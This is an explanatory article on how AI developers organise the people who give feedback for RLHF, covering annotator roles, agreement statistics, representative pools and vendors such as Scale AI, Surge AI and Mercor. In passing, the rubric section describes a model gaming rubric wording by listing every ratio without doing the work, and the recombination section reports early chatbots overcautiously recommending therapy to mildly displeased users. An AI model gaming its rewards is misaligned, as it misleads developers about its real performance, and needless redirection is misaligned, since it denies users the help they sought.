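# Employed expert teams and anonymous crowds as sources of feedback for aligning AI

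## How are the people who give AI feedback organised?

Human feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs, which a developer uses to train or test the model. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next words of an enormous body of text. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any passage, but it follows instructions poorly and will reproduce abuse and errors from its training text. Developers therefore train it further, partly by having people read its answers and record which was better. An annotator is anyone who writes, rates, compares or corrects model outputs for this purpose, whatever their contract.

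Some annotators are salaried employees of the AI company. Others work for vendors, which recruit and manage annotators for developers, or take tasks from open online marketplaces. A great many are unpaid users who choose between two answers. Groups of annotators can differ independently in what they know about the subject, who employs them, whether the developer knows who they are, and how many of them there are. Discussions of feedback often combine these four differences into a single choice between employed expert teams and anonymous crowds.

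### From one comparison to a changed model

The best-known way of using such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because people can often recognise a good answer even though nobody can write a formula for one. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks the method into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, a second model learns from the rankings to score any output. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to adjust the first model.

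*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the steps in detail for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. An annotator received a prompt and between four and nine answers to it, scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as violent content or harmful advice, and then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking could yield 6 to 36 comparisons. Each comparison is a preference label, a record of which output an annotator judged better. The team mostly skipped the second of Coyne's steps, because to save money it had only one person label most comparisons.

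Suppose the prompt asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. A blunt answer is that the pumpkin explodes. A cautious answer is that the result depends on the size, weight and density of the ball. The annotator's instructions call for humility about what one knows, so the annotator ranks the cautious answer first.

That label, with many thousands of others, trains the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts which one an annotator would choose:

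P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The label doesn't record why the annotator preferred an answer, so the reward model has to learn whatever features correlate with being preferred.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the new model's wording drifted from the starting model's. Without a penalty like this, training tends to produce odd outputs that the reward model overrates. This stage used about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all the answers in place of human annotators.

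The pumpkin prompt is real, and the finished InstructGPT answered it with a paragraph of hedging. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility. They did not test this, but if they were right, a line in a guideline helped shape how the product answers. Overall, the labels had a large effect. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate.

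Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation train on the labels without a separate reward model, but they depend on the annotators just as much.

Annotators do more than compare answers. InstructGPT's annotators also wrote example answers for the first round of training, and at the start they wrote the prompts too, because few customers were sending the system instructions yet. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could edit the answer they had chosen, which gave the developer three ranked versions instead of two. Other annotators write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another model uses to score an output. Others do red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful output so that the developer can find and train away the weakness.

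### Five arrangements, four axes

The developer hires and manages salaried staff itself, and knows their names. With a vendor team, the developer buys labels and the vendor manages the people. According to Nathan Lambert's handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a smaller vendor contract costs around $500,000 and might run for a six-week delivery period, vendors favour customers with large budgets or influential brands, and the default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data openly. The volume can be very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from 2026.

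Developers or vendors contract domain experts for their training or experience in a subject, for example physicians for medical answers and professional writers for prose. A paid crowd is a large pool, open or lightly screened, whose members the buyer does not know by name. Unpaid users and voters give judgments while using a product or forum. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a ChatGPT screen that prompts a user to pick the better of two responses, and they presume that the choice will help train a later reward model. Votes on public forums have served the same purpose. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic first trained its early reward models on data that included posts from Reddit and StackExchange, with readers' upvotes as the sign of preference.

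The usual position of each arrangement is this:

| Arrangement | Expertise | Employment | Identifiability to the developer | Pool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff | Generalist or specialist | Employees of the developer | Known by name | A handful to over a thousand |
| Vendor team | Mostly trained generalists, specialists on request | Engaged by the vendor | Known to the vendor, to the developer only by agreement | Tens to many thousands |
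| Contracted domain experts | High in the subject they judge | Freelance or short contract, direct or through a vendor | Usually known, at least by credentials | A few to some hundreds |
| Paid crowd | Mixed and mostly unverified | Pay by task or hour, no lasting employer | An account number, unless the developer makes contact | Large on paper, often small in practice |
| Unpaid users and voters | Mixed and unknown | None | An account at most | Thousands to millions |

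Real cases often depart from these positions. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had an in-house data annotation team of about 1,500 people, its largest team, until September 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Many of them were generalist "AI tutors", who were salaried but had no special field. xAI then dismissed at least 500 of them and turned to hiring specialists. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* adds that the company promised to pay their salaries until their contracts ended on November 30. Salaried feedback work is evidently not always permanent. Conversely, a physician who rates medical answers through an open task platform would be an expert but not an employee, and might be unknown to the developer.

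Developers also add to the confusion by using "crowd worker" for people in quite different positions. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's testing and training, has a section headed "Crowd workers". The passage, which ConductAtlas reproduces, covers people whom outside work platforms engage for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The term doesn't show whether those people are experts, how many there are, or whether Anthropic could name them.

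### Three pipelines from 2022 and 2023

The best sources on who did the annotation are several years old. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents of six model families from five companies and found that most of the information on hiring, training and screening came from the first papers, while later documents contained very little. Three early projects are therefore worth knowing as history, though none is a guide to present practice.

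For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a vendor. In a four-part screening test, the researchers measured how closely each candidate agreed with them in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, graded the candidate's own replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could talk with annotators who did the work full time, and they answered questions in a shared chat room. Most of the annotators lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. About 90% of those who answered a survey had a university degree, but only 19 people answered it. On the four axes, this was a small pool of screened generalists on contract, in close touch with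 the developer.

Anthropic took a looser approach in the same spring. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, where they admitted US-based workers with the platform's "master" status. They also tried MTurk's general and international workforce but thought the data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. The annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, when red-teaming, the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

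Bai and colleagues did not remove anyone for disagreeing either. Instead, they spot-checked the annotators' writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of answers. They checked the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and those who did well joined a Slack channel and corresponded with the researchers by email. The core of this crowd was therefore about half the size of OpenAI's "small" team, and the developer could write to its members individually, so the project is not evidence about large anonymous pools. Bai and colleagues also paid professional writers to compose exemplary conversations. The crowd preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, though the researchers advised readers to treat this result with caution.

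The third project came from Peking University. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, considered MTurk and Upwork but chose a local annotation firm because they wanted legal agreements, face-to-face meetings and more control over the process. The firm kept 70 of about 200 candidates. Those 70 had shown high proficiency in English and matched the researchers' answer key on at least 90% of a test. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a model were asked how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised reply would rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators at first found it hard to judge the two separately, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples, and both the firm and the researchers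 checked finished batches. Dai and colleagues call these 70 people "crowdworkers" too, although they were a vendor's team, selected by a test and trained for the project.

The three projects differ in recruitment, instructions, task and model, so their results can't show which arrangement produces better labels. A fair test of employment, for instance, would have to give the same items and guidelines to people of similar skill under different contracts.

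### Agreement, reliability and validity

Developers most often report label quality as inter-annotator agreement, the share of items on which annotators give the same judgment. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screened group's lower agreement is less surprising given that the test selected for agreement with the researchers and the ability to spot sensitive content, not for agreement with fellow annotators. For comparison, researchers on an earlier OpenAI project agreed with each other about 73% of the time when judging summaries.

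Raw percentages overstate agreement, since two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, 73% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing data and other kinds of scale.

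Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement, or 0.26 on the same rough conversion, and called it poor. But their figure compares crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers, on some 320 items, whereas OpenAI's compares annotators with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most of the methods sections omitted agreement statistics.

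Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that different annotators, or the same annotator on another day, would give the same label. Labels can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what the developer wants to measure. Suppose every item has a right answer and each annotator misses it one time in six, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree on about 72% of items, close to the InstructGPT figure, and a majority vote among several of them would remove most of the mistakes. But if the same trick fools all of them, they agree on the wrong answer every time. Neither an agreement statistic nor a larger pool of annotators will reveal this shared error.

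Anthropic's annotators often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, even though the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful". The links probably made the answers look better, and nobody had expected the annotators to do much fact-checking. The reward model made similar mistakes. On a separate set of test questions, it was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the higher-scoring answer gave the wrong number of US presidential electors. Researchers had written that answer by hand, while the reward model had trained only on machine-written ones, so the example is weak evidence about the annotators.

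To test validity, a developer needs a standard other than the annotators' own consensus. One common method is to include gold items, which are tasks with known answers, among the ordinary tasks. The 90% threshold in Safe RLHF also relied on an answer key written by the researchers, so it could be no more reliable than that key. Questions of taste or values may have no correct answers to put in a key, and Coyne argues that disagreement on them is to be expected if annotators represent a varied public rather than the developer.

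Instructions can also set the wrong target. While collecting InstructGPT's training labels, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". Even perfect agreement among the 40 contractors would not have removed this mismatch between the training instructions and the researchers' priorities.

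## What is an annotator's judgment supposed to represent?

To know whether its labels are valid, a developer has to decide what they should match. Coyne gives three answers: extension, evidence, and authority. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, annotators tell the designers something new about the facts or about what a community believes. Under authority, annotators have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

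The roles differ in how a designer can respond to disagreement with an annotator. If the annotator is an extension of the designer, the designer can overrule the label, since its only purpose was to reproduce the designer's view. If the annotator's judgment is evidence, the designer has a reason to think again. If the annotators have authority, the designer has a reason to comply even while sure that they are wrong, much as the losing side accepts the result of a vote.

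A single annotator has no such standing. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are chosen randomly or to represent the population, and if the designers agree to give them the power. The group then acts as a "mini-legislature", though its discretion may have limits. People whom a company recruits and instructs could still have authority over it, just as governments set up independent agencies and then accept their supervision.

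The roles call for different ways of collecting labels. The table follows Coyne's recommendations, with one change on gold items.

| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | Gold items? | Agreement scores? | Combining votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgments | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, written by the designers | Yes | Majority, with dissent as noise |
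| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Yes, if the key comes from a better source than the annotators | Yes, though they miss shared errors | Usually majority |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | "Would most people find this offensive?" | No | No | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | No | No | A question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual default |

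Coyne treats gold items as a sign of extension, because designers usually write them. That seems too narrow for factual questions, where a developer can take the answers from a reference work. Agreement scores make sense only if all the annotators are trying to find the same correct answer. If a representative sample splits 60 to 40 on whether a joke is offensive, the split is the finding, and recording only the majority's answer loses most of that information.

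### One answer, several questions

Suppose a user with a hangover asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe in a day, and the chatbot gives the limit printed on the packet and adds a joke about the user's liver. An annotator asked only whether the answer is acceptable has to guess whether to judge the dose, the house style or the joke. Coyne advises developers to split such judgments into parts and collect each part separately.

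The dose is a matter of fact, so the right annotators are pharmacists or physicians, who might be asked whether this limit is safe for an adult who has been drinking. Their expertise is what matters, whether they are employees or freelancers. A thousand ordinary users would add little, since most would check the figure against the same packet.

Whether the assistant should joke with people about their health is a matter of company policy. Coyne argues that developers have property and reputational interests in how their products talk, which favours extension for questions of style. The company therefore needs people who have learned its policy, and a pharmacist has no advantage in applying it. The policy's writers can test annotators on gold items and overrule their mistakes. Salaried staff may find the policy easier to learn because they can ask its writers, but InstructGPT's contractors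 could also ask the researchers questions.

Offensiveness depends on what people think, so the developer needs a representative sample to estimate how many people object to the joke. It might also want to know how the joke could hurt someone recovering from alcoholism, but a proportional sample of 50 people might contain nobody in that position. Coyne's distinction between representation and diversity is useful here, because the developer needs a wide range of people to discover such harms.

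Suppose 30% of the sample find the joke offensive. Someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should stop making such jokes. The company can decide for itself whether 30% is too many, or it can give annotators authority by putting the decision to a representative group of them and following the result.

### Which roles mix

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. The project of Bai and colleagues counts as evidence because they let the crowd interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. If it were an extension project, the 63% agreement between that crowd and Anthropic's researchers would directly measure how far the annotators had missed their target. The figure is harder to interpret in an evidence project because the researchers may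 be the ones who are wrong.

Neither project kept strictly to one role. OpenAI's screening question about which groups a candidate felt able to judge makes sense only if annotators know things the designers don't. For Anthropic, Coyne points to a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, through which the researchers' views could have diluted the crowd's. This example is weaker, because Bai and colleagues say they set up the channel to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

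Vague instructions can accidentally mix the roles annotators play. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne suspects that with wording like this, some annotators guess at company policy while others give their own opinion, which could partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. Nobody has tested this on these labels, and InstructGPT's instructions did define each word with examples.

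An annotator's judgment can sometimes coherently represent more than one thing. If a company's policy is to follow the best medical evidence, for example, its policy annotators should be pharmacists. A judgment can also be evidence and carry authority at the same time. People accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be correct and because the jurors were chosen at random.

Extension and authority cannot be combined on the same question. Authority depends on the annotators being independent of the designers. In extension, the designers remove that independence by selecting people who agree with them, training them on worked examples and overruling labels they disagree with. Suppose a company recruits a representative sample of 1,000 people, then drops the 300 who disagree most with its policy team. The remaining 700 may still match the census on age and sex, but on the question at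 issue they now represent the policy team. If the company advertised their labels as the public's decision, it could also seem to have handed the public a responsibility that it had kept.

### The case for representative pools

When annotators are meant to report public opinion or exercise authority over how the AI behaves, the composition and size of the pool matter more than expertise or employment. The developer doesn't need the annotators' names but must know enough about them to tell whom they represent, so a large anonymous crowd can't replace a representative sample.

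In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought feedback on subjects where they expected people and cultures to disagree. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Samples from the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar share. Participants described their background and values, then talked with some of 21 models about subjects they chose and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a response good, and linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile.

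The survey supports treating facts and values differently. On average, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. Their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups from the British and American samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly. Groups of only men or only white people tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the American sample, 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than 100 representative participants did, but non-white people were worse off, which the overall average did not show. No model satisfied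 a majority, and the most popular one in the American sample was the top choice only 45% of the time, although participants saw at most four models at once.

These results are good evidence that the choice of annotators affects who benefits. But PRISM's pool was limited to English speakers and leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues also call the participation "thin", because the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits.

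Annotators in a representative pool also need to see answers that differ in the ways their preferences do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, this difference won't show up, whichever annotators are chosen. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. In English, the models' answers favoured secular and individualist values so consistently that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

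They then tested PRISM itself by keeping its prompts and the models' original answers but replacing the participants' choices with a language model's. To imitate a pool of people who all held a given value, such as traditional belief, the language model always picked the answer closer to that value. Models trained on the new labels barely changed, and with fine-tuning, their answers beat the original model's at a rate close to chance. When the researchers instead had one model write four deliberately different answers to each prompt, the rate rose to about 70–90%. So even a unanimous public could have had little influence on the values tested by choosing among PRISM's answers.

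Zhang and colleagues used varied answers of this kind to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which gives a rough idea of how opinion divides on each one. PRISM had one annotator per prompt, so it can't provide the proportions needed as evidence about public opinion.

### Do companies let the public decide?

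OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's attempt to use the public's judgments to revise its Model Spec, a published account of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls the Spec its internal "north star" for training, evaluation and governance. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a series of contested prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the Spec. Where they differed, researchers and an automated process drafted changes to the Spec. An internal review adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. It was less likely to adopt changes to the higher levels of the company's rules.

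By Coyne's test, this is evidence about public opinion. OpenAI remained free to disagree with it, and sometimes did. It had some good reasons, because participants had ranked answers to particular prompts and may not have considered wider effects such as mass political persuasion. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the drafted changes reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledged that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy.

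Research methods give annotators somewhat more authority. Coyne's examples include jury learning, a 2022 method in which a practitioner chooses which groups of annotators, in what proportions, decide whether a comment counts as toxic. Because the practitioner picks the jury, even this is authority only in a weak sense. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not settle how AI should behave, and suggested that an independent organisation might create preference data with a wider group of stakeholders. In none of these cases did a company promise in advance to follow its annotators' decision. In commercial feedback, annotator authority is so far mostly a proposal, although a company could try it on a small scale, for instance by letting a panel decide whether its assistant may joke about drinking.

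### Putting the parts back together

A developer who splits a judgment into parts has to recombine them, because training usually needs a single score. Weighting the parts equally can rank a dangerous answer above a correct one. Suppose each answer to the paracetamol question receives a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy, for policy and for inoffensiveness. An answer with a dangerous dose and a harmless joke scores 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.67. A correct answer that breaks the style policy and offends half the sample scores 1, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.5. The developer can prevent this by making accuracy a requirement that no other merit can outweigh, but somebody has to make that choice. Coyne leaves the weighting open, noting that any single score already contains some weighting and that choosing the weights belongs to one of the three roles.

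Bai and colleagues found that judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict strongly. A reward model trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance at predicting the other, while training on both largely solved the problem, especially in larger models. Even so, some early chatbots recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers traced this partly to the red-teaming labels, which marked the more harmful reply. From these labels, the model could learn what to avoid, but little about how to answer a harmful request well, for example by explaining the danger and talking the user out of it.

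The later *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) split judgments much more finely, using about 15,000 criteria that OpenAI's 1,000 participants had rated or written for individual prompts. Some conflicted. On a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion called for Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user asked. The researchers scored new answers by adding up the criteria each one met. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore preserve much of the overall judgment, and some of the misses reflect disagreement among participants rather than a loss from splitting. But all the criteria came from one public pool, so the study doesn't test Coyne's proposal to send different parts of a judgment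 to different people.

That proposal has a weakness when the parts of an answer interact. In the paracetamol answer, a pharmacist might approve the dose and a public sample might enjoy the joke, yet the joke could lead the user to take the limit less seriously. Neither group would catch this if the developer showed the pharmacist only the dose and asked the public only about offence. One remedy is to show the pharmacist the complete answer and ask what dose a user would probably take after reading it.

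## Why did AI companies move from general crowds to specialists?

In 2022, careful generalists could teach a chatbot a great deal because its worst mistakes, such as ignoring the question or insulting the user, were easy to spot without specialist training. Models then caught up with generalists on many tasks, and developers began training them to do professional work as well as to chat. By 2026, developers were paying doctors, lawyers and engineers for feedback, and one of their largest suppliers, Mercor, had been founded after ChatGPT's release. Some of the money also moved for a reason that had little to do with expertise. After Meta bought almost half of the best-known vendor, some of Meta's rivals took their business elsewhere.

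### When an ordinary label stops helping

Corrections improve a model only if the person is right more often than the model when the two disagree. Suppose an annotator answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 60% of the same questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The annotator is right and the model wrong on 32% of the questions, while the reverse happens on 12%, so a developer who always sides with the annotator will be right in nearly three out of four disagreements.

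If the model improves to 90% while the annotator stays at 80%, the annotator is right and the model wrong on only 8% of the questions. The reverse happens on 18%, so siding with the annotator makes the model worse. An expert who is right 98% of the time would still be right in about 84% of disagreements. In practice, the model and the annotator make mistakes on the same questions more often than this calculation assumes, and several annotators voting together can do better than one. The calculation also applies only to questions with right answers, so it is irrelevant when the developer wants to know what people like.

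An early sign of this change came in 2022, when the crd workers employed by Bai and colleagues slightly preferred the trained model's replies to those of professional writers. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had received for judging whether an article supports its summary. The models matched the human labels on 70–74% of items, about as often as the humans had matched one another. An older model trained on human labels for this task still tracked people's judgments more closely, so ordinary labels were still useful. But developers have less reason to buy more of them when a model can produce similar labels at much lower cost.

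Developers also found ways to reward a model without human feedback. Gehrmann describes two popular substitutes. One is "verifiable rewards", where a program checks, for example, whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. The other is using models to assess outputs. People are most useful on the remaining tasks, including much professional work, where no program can check the answer and no model can yet judge it reliably.

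### How a rubric item becomes a reward

Most people can tell which of two chat replies they prefer, but far fewer can tell whether a loan memo omits something that would cost the lender money. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year, owes $160 million and wants to borrow $60 million more. Its existing loan agreement limits its total debt to five times its annual earnings. A developer has a model write a memo advising the lender's committee, and asks a credit analyst to write a rubric for grading it.

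The analyst knows to check the limit. The new loan would bring the debt to $220 million, or 5.5 times earnings, which would break the existing agreement. The analyst gives this check the most points in the rubric. The model then writes two memos. Memo A points out the breach and recommends a smaller loan. Memo B is just as well written but recommends approval because the business looks healthy.

| Rubric item | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
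|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the loan would take debt to 5.5 times earnings, above the limit | 5 | Met | Missed |
| Gives current debt correctly as 4 times earnings | 2 | Met | Met |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 3 | Met | Met |
| Reward (points earned ÷ points available) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person, checks whether each memo meets each item, and a simple program adds up the points. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the developer compares each memo's reward with the average for that task, here 0.75. Training then makes the model more likely to write memos like A, which is 0.25 above the average, and less likely to write memos like B, which is 0.25 below it.

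Without the analyst's first item, both memos would score five out of five and earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from the difference between them. A generalist could easily have applied that item, since it only requires looking for a number and a warning, but knowing to include it took expertise.

A preference label covers one pair of answers, while a rubric can score every memo the model writes for that task, perhaps thousands of them. A few hours of an expensive specialist's work can therefore produce a lot of feedback. But if the analyst misreads how the agreement defines earnings, the judge will apply the wrong limit to every memo, and the error won't show up as disagreement among annotators because only one person wrote the item.

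A model can also learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric without doing the work, for example by listing every ratio it can calculate and warning about all of them. Gehrmann recounts an earlier case of this problem, in which researchers rewarded models for using the same words as a reference text and the models produced clumsy text that scored well. Separate rewards for separate qualities can reduce the damage from optimizing a single score, but someone still has to read the memos to see whether they have improved.

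Banks and law firms already have standards for this work that AI developers could use as rubrics. But Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, says in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that companies don't want to hand over data that would let developers automate much of what they sell. Developers therefore hire people who used to work at such companies and understand how they operate. Foody has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is plausible, and it accounts for the demand for former insiders better than a general wish for cleverer annotators would.

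Professional tasks also involve more than text. An accountant moves between spreadsheets, email and accounting software, and an AI agent has to do the same. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. An expert can set a task in one of these copies and write a rubric that lists what the agent should have done by the end.

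### Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Scale AI, founded in 2016, was long the best-known vendor of training data, with Google, Meta and OpenAI among its customers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new superintelligence unit. Meta's rivals had to consider whether it might learn about their plans through Scale. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), Google planned to cut ties with Scale, and OpenAI was winding down its work there a week after its finance chief had said it intended to continue. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that OpenAI denied that it was leaving because of any risk to its trade secrets.

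Scale soon laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. Scale told staff that it had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. In Newsio's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), its finance chief said that Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs", though he would not name customers. Scale told Forbes, for *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), that its revenue had risen from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025. But its new chief executive had shifted investment from labelling towards AI applications for large companies and government, so total revenue is a poor measure of how much feedback Scale still sells.

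Surge AI had overtaken Scale before Meta's investment. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded it in 2020 without outside money. Nguyen (2025), in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*, gives its 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion, well above Scale's that year. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* puts the 2025 figure at $1.4 billion and describes a curated network of doctors, lawyers and research scientists. Chen also reports more than a million contractors, so this curated network must be very large.

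Mercor, which began in 2023 and matches experienced professionals with AI developers, has grown fastest. Its revenue figures should be read with care because they reportedly count everything customers pay, although Mercor passes much of it on to the experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Most are also annualised, meaning that the company multiplies a recent period's sales up to a full year. Mercor's own engineers describe the growth in *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026). The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* draws on financial documents, and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) repeats a figure that Foody posted on X.

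| Period | Mercor's gross revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $100 million, annualised | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | Over $450 million, annualised | SiliconANGLE |
| Early 2026 | Over $1 billion, annualised | Brazeal and Shimozawa |
| January to June 2026 | $614 million, actual | The Information |
| June 2026 | Over $2 billion, annualised | Riley |

Foody's $2 billion implies sales of about $167 million in June alone, while the documents imply an average of about $102 million a month for the half-year. Both can be true if sales were climbing steeply, but the $2 billion is one very good month projected over a year, not money Mercor had actually billed. About 91% of the billings shown in the documents came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

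On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom were among the investors. Part of the money went to employees who sold shares, and Mercor hasn't disclosed how much was left for the business. The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), describes the next market as ordinary companies that want to test and train AI agents on their own work. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that Mercor also hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers.

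### Well paid and part-time

Specialists can earn far more than people usually expect from online piecework. Mercor's contractors averaged $95 an hour, and some radiologists earned up to $375, according to Staton's *A profile of Mercor* in the Financial Times. Brazeal and Shimozawa report that in May 2026 the company paid over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. At the average rate, that is about five hours of work a week each. By August the total had passed $4 million a day for the same number of people, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That would be about ten hours a week if the average rate had not changed. Giving feedback is therefore probably a sideline or an occasional source of income for most of these people.

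In its announcement, Mercor described more than five million experts in its network as "getting paid" to train models. Only 30,000 were active in a week, so fewer than one in a hundred seem to be working at any one time. Mercor itself lists just over 400 employees. The shift to specialists has therefore changed the expertise of annotators much more than their employment. They remain independent contractors, and vendors draw them from pools as large as any crowd's. As with other vendor teams, the AI developer may not know their names.

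The large developers still buy much of this work from outside. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, and Surge also supplies all three. Meta holds 49% of Scale. It also bought from Mercor until a data breach in spring 2026 ended the relationship, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). It isn't clear from these purchases how many annotators the four companies employ directly, though their researchers have at least written instructions and checked labels, as they did for InstructGPT.

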